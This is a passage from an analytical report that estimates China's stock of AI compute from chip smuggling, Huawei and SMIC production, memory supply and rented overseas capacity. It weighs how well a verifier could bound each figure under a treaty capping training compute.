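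This calculation gives 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. A verifier could not count on repeating it under a compute cap. Dealers advertise openly because they want buyers and have no reason to fear their own government. If Beijing were hiding its purchases from inspectors, it could tell the dealers to stop advertising.

### Combining two estimates that share evidence

Every smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China, so both calculations estimate the same total. Epoch AI combines them by repeatedly drawing a value from each and averaging the two, with more weight on the diversion side. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale side's 700,000 than to the diversion side's 530,000, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging draws from such distributions pushes the median up.

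Averaging also narrows the interval. Its low end, 290,000, is above the low end of either calculation, because two independent draws are rarely both very low. This narrowing is justified only if the errors are independent. If they always moved together, the same weights would put the median between 530,000 and 615,000, the low end at about 200,000 or less, and the high end between 1.6 and 1.95 million. The high end matters most to a verifier, and it could be 20 per cent higher than the published figure.

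The two sides share some evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the list of resale cases, but they add up to only about 9,000 H100e. The larger overlap may be between the $1 billion of chips the *Financial Times* traced and the Super Micro case. The newspaper's reporting covered April to July 2025, and prosecutors date the $510 million in the Super Micro case to April and May. The article repeatedly mentioned Super Micro as a brand popular with smugglers, though it also named Dell and Asus. Epoch AI acknowledges it can't tell how many of the chips are the same.

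In a better-designed study, that overlap would be the most useful evidence. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second sample. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch was about a quarter of the population. This method, capture–recapture, uses the formula *N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m*, where *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the two samples and *m* is the number of individuals in both. Suppose investigators have the serial numbers of 150,000 diverted chips, and someone reads the serial numbers of 1,000 smuggled chips in China. The estimated total is about 600,000 if 250 of those chips are on the list, and 1.5 million if 100 are. This way, the analyst would measure the detection rate instead of borrowing it from research on tax evasion.

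The design requires identifying individual chips in both samples, and the hair dryer in the Super Micro case suggests that printed labels aren't reliable enough for this. The second sample must also be independent of the first. If reporters in China visit data centres that prosecutors have already written about, they will find too many matches and the estimate will be too low. Sampling only small dealers while front companies deliver straight to large users will produce too few matches and an estimate that is too high. The second sample also needs to cover many sites, because smugglers move chips in batches and a thousand chips from one data centre may all have come in one shipment.

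The public evidence contains nothing close to this. The five shared cases don't count as recaptures, because a case is in both lists only when the same reporting described how the chips left the supply chain and how someone sold them. Liu's *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* reports a recent discovery that is more independent. The Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through monitoring systems linked to China Telecom's network. But the firm could not work out where the chips physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Thirty-two chips would fill only four ordinary servers, which could easily have come from a single shipment.

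### Two other estimates

The think tank CNAS published the first widely used estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), with a median of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS models two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the second, a real cloud company acts as a front, buying in bulk from server makers and sending part of its stock on to China. The second route closely resembles what prosecutors later alleged in the Super Micro case.

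CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for individual cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS describes the data as patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may have advertised the same servers, or offered chips they had not yet obtained, which would inflate the total. But the listings also leave out chips that dealers had already sold.

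*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, extends the estimate to 2025 by adding its own median of 312,000 H100e for that year to the 140,000 for 2024, for a total of 452,000. It counts every chip from 2024 as an H100 or equivalent, but Epoch AI estimates that a third of the chips in the think tank's model were older A100s, which would lower the 2024 figure to about 103,000 H100e.

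| H100e smuggled (90% interval) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (17,500–780,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (193,500–1,345,000) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

ChinaTalk calculates its cumulative range by adding the low ends of its two yearly estimates and, separately, the high ends. The resulting range is correct if the errors in both years move together, but too wide if they don't. This method is safer for a verifier who wants an upper bound.

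The three estimates are closely related, so their similar totals do little to confirm one another. ChinaTalk borrowed its figure for 2024 and modelled its simulation on the earlier one. Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from the same source, and thanks people behind both of the other estimates for their feedback. If the original figures for dealers and their sales are wrong, all three totals will be wrong in the same direction.

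The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates also change by very different amounts when a new case becomes public. When the Super Micro case broke, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose by 72,000 H100e, from 240,000 to 312,000. In Epoch AI's diversion calculation, the same case contributes about 340,000 H100e at the midpoint of its range, because the model divides the size of the case by the detection rate. Analysts can evidently disagree by a factor of almost five about what the same indictment implies.

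### Cases since April 2026

The biggest new allegation appeared in November 2026. The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* linked shipments of at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Alice Huang, who used to control Megaspeed and is not related to Nvidia's chief executive. According to Grunewald's summary, two people who know her told The Information that Chinese companies had moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, most were H100s and H200s, so they would amount to roughly 240,000 H100e.

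Analysts may have already counted some of these 240,000 chips in other cases. Grunewald calls the overlap with Megaspeed's purchases unclear, but the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips seem to be mostly Blackwells rather than H100s or H200s. The Super Micro case covers about 80,000 chips. Even if every chip in both cases were among the 240,000, about 110,000 would be new.

The allegation has only partial support. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) describes filings in a Chinese central-bank registry of equipment that companies have used to raise finance. Firms linked to Huang listed up to 764 servers and computing modules there. At eight chips each, that would be about 6,100 chips, or 2.5 per cent of the alleged 240,000. Companies don't finance all their hardware this way, so the smaller count doesn't rule out the larger one.

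The filings don't name the chips in these servers, but one entry lists 1,024 processors with a combined speed of 989 petaflops, or about 966 trillion operations per second each. That is very close to the speed of an H100 and more than six times that of an H20. It also fits the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so Reuters doesn't call the chips illegal.

Blackwell chips are harder to explain innocently, because the H200 is the most powerful chip Washington licenses for China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The hardware included at least one rack of GB300s, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The site seems to be the Yangtze River Delta complex in the central-bank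 filings, so an analyst who added the hardware in these reports to the hardware in the filings could count some of it twice.

Other new evidence doesn't include a usable count of smuggled chips. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing filings indicate Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Reuters' *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes internal records that show $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts but don't show any hardware reaching China.

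If the 240,000 chips are real and none of them were in the database, the alleged total would rise to 522,000 H100e. Applying the same accuracy and detection rates would then give 1.67 million, which is above the top of Epoch AI's interval and would mean that smuggling is much larger than analysts thought. But the model's median of 660,000 already includes more than 400,000 H100e that nobody had reported by April, and the new chips may be among them. In that case, the total would stay the same and the detection rate would be over 60 per cent, much higher than analysts thought.

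Some of the 240,000 chips may also have arrived in 2026, after the period Epoch AI covers. If smuggling continued at its 2025 pace, it would add another 480,000 H100e and bring the total to about 1.1 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI does not make this forecast, and it notes that the authorities have broken up several large operations, which may have slowed smuggling.

### Nvidia's view

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, as Grunewald recounts. In October 2026, after the discovery on China Telecom's network, the company called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", Tom's Hardware reported. By 3 December, Huang had told the Senate Banking Committee that he does believe people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). PBS News described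 this as an admission under pressure from several lawmakers (*3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang adds that no company can stop smuggling alone, but he gives no estimate of its scale.

The "drop in the bucket" description is defensible if the comparison is with the world's compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, and the top of its interval is about 7 per cent. A company that sells most of its chips elsewhere could reasonably regard that as small.

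Smuggled chips make up about 20 per cent of China's total compute at the low end of the interval and 57 per cent at the high end. These shares assume that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025. For smuggling to be less than 5 per cent of the total, it would have to be under about 63,000 H100e. Half of the Super Micro servers would exceed that, if the estimated mix of chips is right. To defend the claim for China, Nvidia would have to show that the Super Micro indictment and most of the other allegations are badly wrong.

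If an agreement limits the size of training runs, even small amounts of smuggled compute matter. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the roughly 29,000 H100e that prosecutors say reached China in a few weeks of 2025 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. A run of that size is ten times the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, and a hundred times the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

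## Modelling domestic chip production

Accelerators that China makes for its own use don't cross a border or appear in a foreign company's sales. Huawei, the country's largest designer of AI chips, doesn't publish how many it makes. Outsiders therefore estimate production from factory capacity, starting with the number of silicon wafers that SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, can process in a month.

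### From wafers to finished chips

A factory prints many copies of a circuit on each wafer and then cuts the wafer into dies. The share of dies that work is the yield. A packaging plant joins the working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and some of the assemblies fail. Output therefore depends on whichever runs out first, dies or memory:

**finished chips = packaging survival rate × the smaller of (wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)**

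*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, provides several inputs for modelling production of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Each 910C contains two large dies, and CSIS calculates that about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer. Industry sources told CSIS that roughly 75 per cent of 910Cs survive packaging.

CSIS heard that yield was 20 per cent, while the *Financial Times* reported about 40 per cent in February 2025. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work at reduced performance. A verifier who wants an upper bound should probably use the higher figure, since a slow accelerator still adds to a country's compute.

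Estimates of SMIC's capacity vary just as much. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites a Nikkei report of fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month and a model by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which SMIC approaches 50,000 in 2025. SMIC also uses these wafers for phone chips and other products. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Ascends get a relatively low share because smaller chips have better yields. The shares in this example are therefore illustrative.

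| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers per month | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Share used for Ascends | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Yield | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Working dies per year | 384,000 | 2.16 million | 9.6 million |
| 910Cs per year, with unlimited memory | 144,000 | 810,000 | 3.6 million |

The high result is 25 times the low one. Yield accounts for a factor of 2, wafers for 2.5, and the share used for Ascends for 5. Even if the share ranged only from 15 to 45 per cent, a factor of 3, it would affect the result more than either of the other inputs.

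The share is also the hardest input to bound, because a government can change it by decree. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Beijing was already rationing SMIC's capacity to favour Huawei. A cautious verifier would have to assume that SMIC uses every advanced wafer for Ascends, which doubles the high result to 7.2 million chips a year.

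Memory supply lowers that ceiling considerably. A 910C needs eight stacks of the HBM that Huawei has stockpiled, and Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks from abroad. If a quarter of the assemblies fail, the whole stock is enough for about 1.2 million 910Cs.

### The dies from TSMC

A calculation that starts from SMIC's wafers leaves out anything Huawei gets from foreign factories. Huawei's largest known stock of dies came from TSMC, which says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, ordered chips from TSMC that matched the die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, dates the production to 2023 and 2024.

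The scheme came to light in autumn 2024, when the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a TSMC die inside. Claims Journal (2025), carrying a Reuters investigation, reports that TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. It also reports that the Commerce Department ordered TSMC in November to stop shipping advanced AI chips to China, and put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025. The department issued the Foundry Rule that same month. CSIS explains that the rule allows only approved companies to order advanced chips from foundries such as TSMC.

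Estimates of the number of dies rose as investigators learned more. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million. By April 2025 Lennart Heim of RAND put the number at nearly 3 million, and Patel and colleagues now estimate more than 2.9 million. After packaging losses, that is enough for about 1.1 million 910Cs. Each 910C has about 76 per cent of an H100's peak speed, so the dies could provide roughly 830,000 H100e. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all finished chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

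The dies were also cheap. In a study of Huawei's roadmap, Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million. In the Super Micro case, servers of similar value contained only about 29,000 H100e. Huawei still had to pay for memory and packaging, but an investigator who ranked suspicious transactions by value would have badly underrated this one.

The orders were also small for TSMC. At 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies need at least 36,000 wafers. TSMC processes around 1.3 million wafers a month, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, so the orders took up roughly a thousandth of the wafers it processes in two years. TSMC made the dies itself, but either didn't identify the customer behind them or didn't act on it.

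Before the teardown, an analyst who added up SMIC's output, Nvidia's sales and a guess at smuggling would have missed Huawei's entire stock of TSMC-made dies. The teardown showed where the dies came from, but opening one chip can't show how many others exist. Counting them requires TSMC's order records, which investigators could get because TSMC depends on American technology and was cooperating with Washington.

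Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights has since also found TSMC dies in several 910Cs. China put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entities List in response to its reporting on these dies, according to American Affairs. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still uses front companies to get network switches and server processors from TSMC, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity free for Ascends.

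### How many Ascends did Huawei make in 2025?

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" Ascend chips, as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Three months later, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs. Converted to H100e by peak speed, the two figures are at most 152,000 for Kessler, assuming every chip was a 910C, and about 555,000 for Patel and colleagues. The difference of about 400,000 H100e is as large as Epoch AI's estimate of all the compute China has officially bought from Nvidia since 2022.

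The two figures may not measure the same thing. Patel and colleagues count finished chips, whether the dies came from SMIC or TSMC. Kessler spoke of production capacity and may have meant only what Chinese factories could make, in which case both figures could be right. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei also shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each. Allowing for packaging losses, Huawei needed about 2.6 million dies for the two years' shipments combined, and TSMC had supplied 2.9 million, so SMIC may have contributed almost nothing.

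McGuire suggests that TSMC may have made the vast majority of Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues instead expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei had the memory to use. If they were right, Huawei entered 2026 with more than two million spare dies and could turn them into accelerators as soon as it found memory. Shipment figures would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which account is right.

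Later evidence on total shipments favours the higher figure. The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000, though as recently as July 2025 its newsletter cited a target of 400,000 (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). IDC's count is the more useful check because several inputs to Epoch AI's estimate come from SemiAnalysis.

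Huawei's revenue is a rougher test. It is good evidence against sales of only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but it doesn't confirm 800,000. Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. If it sold 200,000, the average price was $37,500, close to what Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's far faster B300. That price seems implausibly high. But 812,000 chips would have sold for only about $9,200 each, and Blablová and Rahman give a price of around $16,000 for the weaker 910B. Huawei may have offered large discounts or kept many chips for its own data centres.

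McGuire's December 2025 analysis shows how an upper bound can be set too low. Its deliberately aggressive scenario has Huawei making 800,000 chips in 2025, which McGuire describes as double the highest public estimates, although SemiAnalysis had already published a figure of 805,000. IDC's later count was slightly above 800,000. A treaty that used McGuire's median assumption of 400,000 as a ceiling would have missed about half of Huawei's shipments.

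Washington's estimates also changed sharply within six months. In December 2025, according to the House Select Committee, officials justified selling H200s to China partly by saying that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI's current estimate for that model is 430,000. The low figure in June supported the claim that export controls were working, while the high one in December supported loosening them. A rival accused of breaking a cap would certainly point this out, though it doesn't prove that policy shaped either estimate.

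Huawei is also only part of the domestic industry. IDC counted 1.65 million accelerators from all Chinese vendors in 2025, including 265,000 from Alibaba's chip unit. DIGITIMES forecasts 2.12 million high-end cloud accelerators from Chinese vendors in 2026, a 136 per cent increase, which implies only about 900,000 in 2025. The two firms seem to use different thresholds for what counts as an AI chip, and a cap would need a stated threshold.

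### The memory bottleneck

Until recently, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) gave outsiders their best upper limit on Huawei's chip output, because nearly all of that memory came from foreign companies. The US announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024, after the plan had leaked in August, and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks to China in total, including 7 million between the announcement and the deadline.

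Smuggling then made the ceiling less certain. According to Patel and colleagues, two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. Epoch AI estimates how much memory the pair sold by treating any unusual increase in their published revenue as HBM sales at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues believe this route has closed, though others may exist.

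In September 2025 they predicted that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 as the foreign stock ran out. They expected CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, to make about 2 million stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Huawei instead changed its designs, and Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 output will be the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses a slower, more plentiful type of memory.

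| Forecast | Huawei's output in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs with CXMT's memory only |
| McGuire | 1 million (high scenario: 2 million) | Half 910Cs, half 950s |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Four memory sources, including 750,000 chips without HBM |
| US officials, quoted by the House Select Committee on China | "A few million" | Capacity for 910Cs |

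Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and judged it unsuitable for leading models or large-scale use. They may be right about performance, since the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei designed it for processing the user's input, a stage of running a model that depends less on bandwidth. But every 950PR counts towards a cap expressed in H100e, so a ceiling based on HBM applies only as long as the rival keeps building chips that need HBM.

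Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100e, less than 4 per cent of the compute it expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Huawei's compute would be only 6 per cent of Nvidia's. McGuire's high scenario gives a similar figure of 4 per cent, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 880,000 H100e could still complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about a month.

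Domestic memory production should grow quickly. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise the capacity it devotes to HBM from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100e in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI estimates 12 million to 18 million. That one year's output would be at least four times the 2.5 million to 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimates for all of China today.

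### From counting chips to counting tools

Imports still supplied most of China's accelerators in 2025. According to IDC, Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of the 4 million sold there. As domestic output grows, Nvidia's revenue and the smuggling cases will cover less of China's total supply. Samsung's sales will also become less informative as CXMT's memory replaces Samsung's. A foreign verifier would then have to examine the machines, spare parts and materials that Chinese factories still buy abroad.

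Several types of chipmaking machine, like advanced chips, have only a few makers in the world. Factories buy these machines months or years before making chips, so the purchases give advance warning. But the purchases indicate how much a factory could produce, which may be far more than its actual output.

The resulting bound can be loose, as it is for lithography machines, which print the circuits. Industry sources told CSIS in December 2024 that SMIC had enough of them for 85,000 wafers a month across its two most advanced plants. If SMIC used all that capacity for Ascends at a 40 per cent yield, it could make about 12 million 910Cs a year, given enough memory. That ceiling is valid but not very useful, because it is 15 times what Huawei shipped in 2025.

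A verifier can get a tighter bound from whichever machine is scarcest. SMIC was making only about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month because it lacked American equipment for etching, deposition and inspection. In early 2025 it acquired such equipment from other Chinese factories, CSIS's sources say. Two of them, SiEn and Pensun, had assured American suppliers that they would make only less advanced chips and denied any affiliation with Huawei. The transfer allowed SMIC to plan for 50,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. An analyst's plant-by-plant count of machines would have given a bound that was too low by a factor of 2.5 within months, but a national count would have held if it treated every suitable machine in China as available for AI chips.

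Some machines are missing from the official count. In February 2026 the US toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay more than $252 million over 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC, worth about $126 million, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). Legal purchases are much larger and may be the greater problem. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's network of factories spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier. They also note that China can legally buy an older ASML lithography machine, the NXT:1980, capable of 7-nanometre production. A verifier therefore has to count tools sold for ordinary chips, which raises the upper bound.

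Tools can also sit idle. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not yet have the supporting machines to form production lines. Analysts who assumed that each purchase added output immediately would have overestimated SMIC's production. They would also underestimate the later increase, when a few missing machines arrived and whole lines started up at once.

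Purchases of spare parts and materials should track a factory's output more closely than tool purchases do, unless the buyer is stockpiling. Machines in constant use need replacement parts, and each wafer consumes light-sensitive coatings and process gases. But a wafer of phone chips needs much the same supplies as a wafer of Ascend AI chips. These purchases can therefore help bound the number of wafers, but not the share used for AI, which is the largest source of uncertainty in the worked example.

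The bound will also weaken as China makes more of its own equipment. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei has created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, and SiCarrier recently raised $2.8 billion. Each Chinese machine that replaces an import leaves one fewer foreign sales record to count. A verifier could then try to count the components inside Chinese machines, some of which still come from Europe and Japan, but each step up the supply chain makes the link to the number of accelerators less direct.

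Analysts can probably still use purchases of foreign tools to rule out very large increases in Chinese output for the next few years, but not to distinguish between half a million Ascend chips a year and several million, which is the range that would matter for most caps on a country's total stock.

### Could China hide a chip factory?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. As the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, a smaller and simpler factory would be enough. They think inspectors would still find such a factory more easily than a hidden data centre of the corresponding size.

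The argument is strongest for the newest chips, which need ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. It is weaker for the Ascend 910C, since SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips without those machines. At a 40 per cent yield, a line processing 1,000 wafers a month, or 2 per cent of the capacity SMIC planned for the end of 2025, could supply about 144,000 910Cs a year, equivalent to 109,000 H100e.

Building such a line in secret would still be difficult. Even a small one needs experienced engineers and nearly every type of machine that a large one does. CSIS notes that low production also slows the learning that improves yields, so a small secret line's yield might stay nearer 20 per cent, and it would then make half as many chips. At the higher yield, its 910Cs would also need about 1.5 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a year, three-quarters of what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT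 to make in 2026. Huawei could avoid that constraint with a design like the 950PR, but the chips would perform less well.

A government would find it easier to hide what a factory makes than to hide the factory itself. Pensun and SiEn didn't conceal their buildings, but told suppliers that they made older types of chip and had nothing to do with Huawei. China will have more sites where this could work. The *Financial Times* reported that Huawei had three factories under construction with more combined capacity than SMIC's comparable lines, according to Geopolitechs. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, can now reportedly make 7-nanometre chips too, according to heise online. Satellites can photograph all of these buildings, but the images can't show whether the wafers inside hold phone chips or accelerators.

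A factory could even declare every wafer honestly but understate its yield. In the high case of the worked example, SMIC uses 25,000 wafers a month for Ascends. If 40 per cent of the dies worked and SMIC reported 30 per cent, it could write off a quarter of its good dies as scrap. With enough memory, those dies would become 900,000 undeclared 910Cs a year, or about 680,000 H100e. Outside analysts would have little chance of noticing, because their estimates of SMIC's yield differ by a factor of two.

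## Adding the sources up: estimates of China's total compute

ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate is the most complete public attempt to add up all these sources. It estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The calculation follows the accounting identity, except that it adds compute rented abroad and does not subtract failed chips.

| Source | Best estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
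|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the best-known part of the total and add the least uncertainty. Smuggled and rented chips account for about 85 per cent of the gap between the best estimate and the top of the range.

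### Chips inside China

Epoch AI's figures imply a total about a million H100e smaller than ChinaTalk's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or a little over 1.1 million H100e. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000, gives about 1.8 million. ChinaTalk's total without rented compute is also 1.8 million, so rented compute accounts for almost all of the difference.

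The close match is partly luck, because two differences between the estimates nearly cancel out. ChinaTalk includes about 204,000 H100e from smaller Chinese chip designers such as Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon, while Epoch AI's ownership data cover only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. But Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling is 208,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's. Including the smaller designers and using the higher smuggling estimate would give a total of about 2 million H100e.

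The two totals also share most of their data. ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports and Huawei's chips from Epoch AI, and these make up 64 per cent of its total for compute inside China. If Epoch AI has the wrong average price for the H20 or overestimates the speed of Huawei's chips, both totals will be wrong.

Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, records published in October 2026 suggest that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. Ten per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 would be about 2 million H100e. This method can detect some smuggled chips. For example, China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. But it relies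 on estimates of domestic production, so it can't show how many chips Huawei made.

China has about 5 per cent of the world's compute by recorded ownership, 9 per cent with Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips added, and 14 per cent with ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute added as well. Anyone quoting one of these shares therefore has to say what it includes. The scope can also change within a single source. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the group added smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April. At its median estimate, that change alone would have raised China's total by more than half.

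### Counting the work instead of the chips

ChinaTalk also estimated the total from how much computing China's AI industry needs. By its count, chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other services require 237,000 H100e running continuously. The chips that run them are busy about 55 per cent of the time, which implies 431,000 installed. Training needs another 128,000. To get the training figure, ChinaTalk took the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised that number by half for suspected underreporting, and extended the result to 20 laboratories and several other kinds of model.

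These add up to about 558,000 H100e, which ChinaTalk treats as a minimum. It then assumes that only 20 per cent of China's fleet is working at any moment and divides by that share to get 2.8 million, the same as the count of chips. The two analysts did not compare numbers until both had finished.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The total would be 5.6 million if 10 per cent of the fleet were at work and 1.9 million if 30 per cent were, and ChinaTalk considers that whole range plausible. The calculation also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes serving chips that are idle 45 per cent of the time and training chips that are idle for eight months a year. Dividing only the compute at work, about 271,000 H100e on average, by 20 per cent gives 1.4 million. The original figure would be right if 20 per cent meant the share of chips that companies have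 installed and put into service, but then four-fifths of the chips China has acquired would be in boxes, in transit or in reserve.

A verifier relying on a demand estimate would also miss a hidden government training cluster, because it would add nothing to the demand that outsiders can see. ChinaTalk can estimate the load from public chatbots because they have users, but it notes that military AI leaves almost no public trace. It is least confident in its figure of 45,000 H100e for government surveillance, military and industrial systems.

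### Chips rented abroad

More than a third of ChinaTalk's total consists of chips that are outside China and belong to someone else. Grunewald judged in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, compared with 52 per cent in ChinaTalk's figures. The small difference could come from growth in Chinese production since April, or from a lower estimate of smuggling or renting.

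Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese firms rent. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers, and none would say. It therefore estimated a range for each known project, including a large ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied the result to allow for unreported projects.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set a lower and an upper bound on the compute China rents. Press reports of particular deals support at least 670,000 H100e. For the ceiling, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, and then subtracted the compute that American AI laboratories use, which left about 9 million. King thinks the true figure is probably near the low end, but the ceiling is about 13 times the floor.

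Rented compute may also grow quickly. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a *South China Morning Post* forecast that it will rise from about 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, which would equal ChinaTalk's current total for all sources. The forecast came out before Washington's November rule on remote access, which could prevent much of the increase.

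Whether these chips belong in a rival's total depends on what the cap is for. A model trained in Malaysia is as capable as one trained in Shanghai, so an agreement that limits training has to cover them. But the owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer, and the host government can send inspectors. If the concern is that a state will leave the agreement and race ahead, chips on its own territory are much more dangerous than rented chips abroad, which it could lose quickly.

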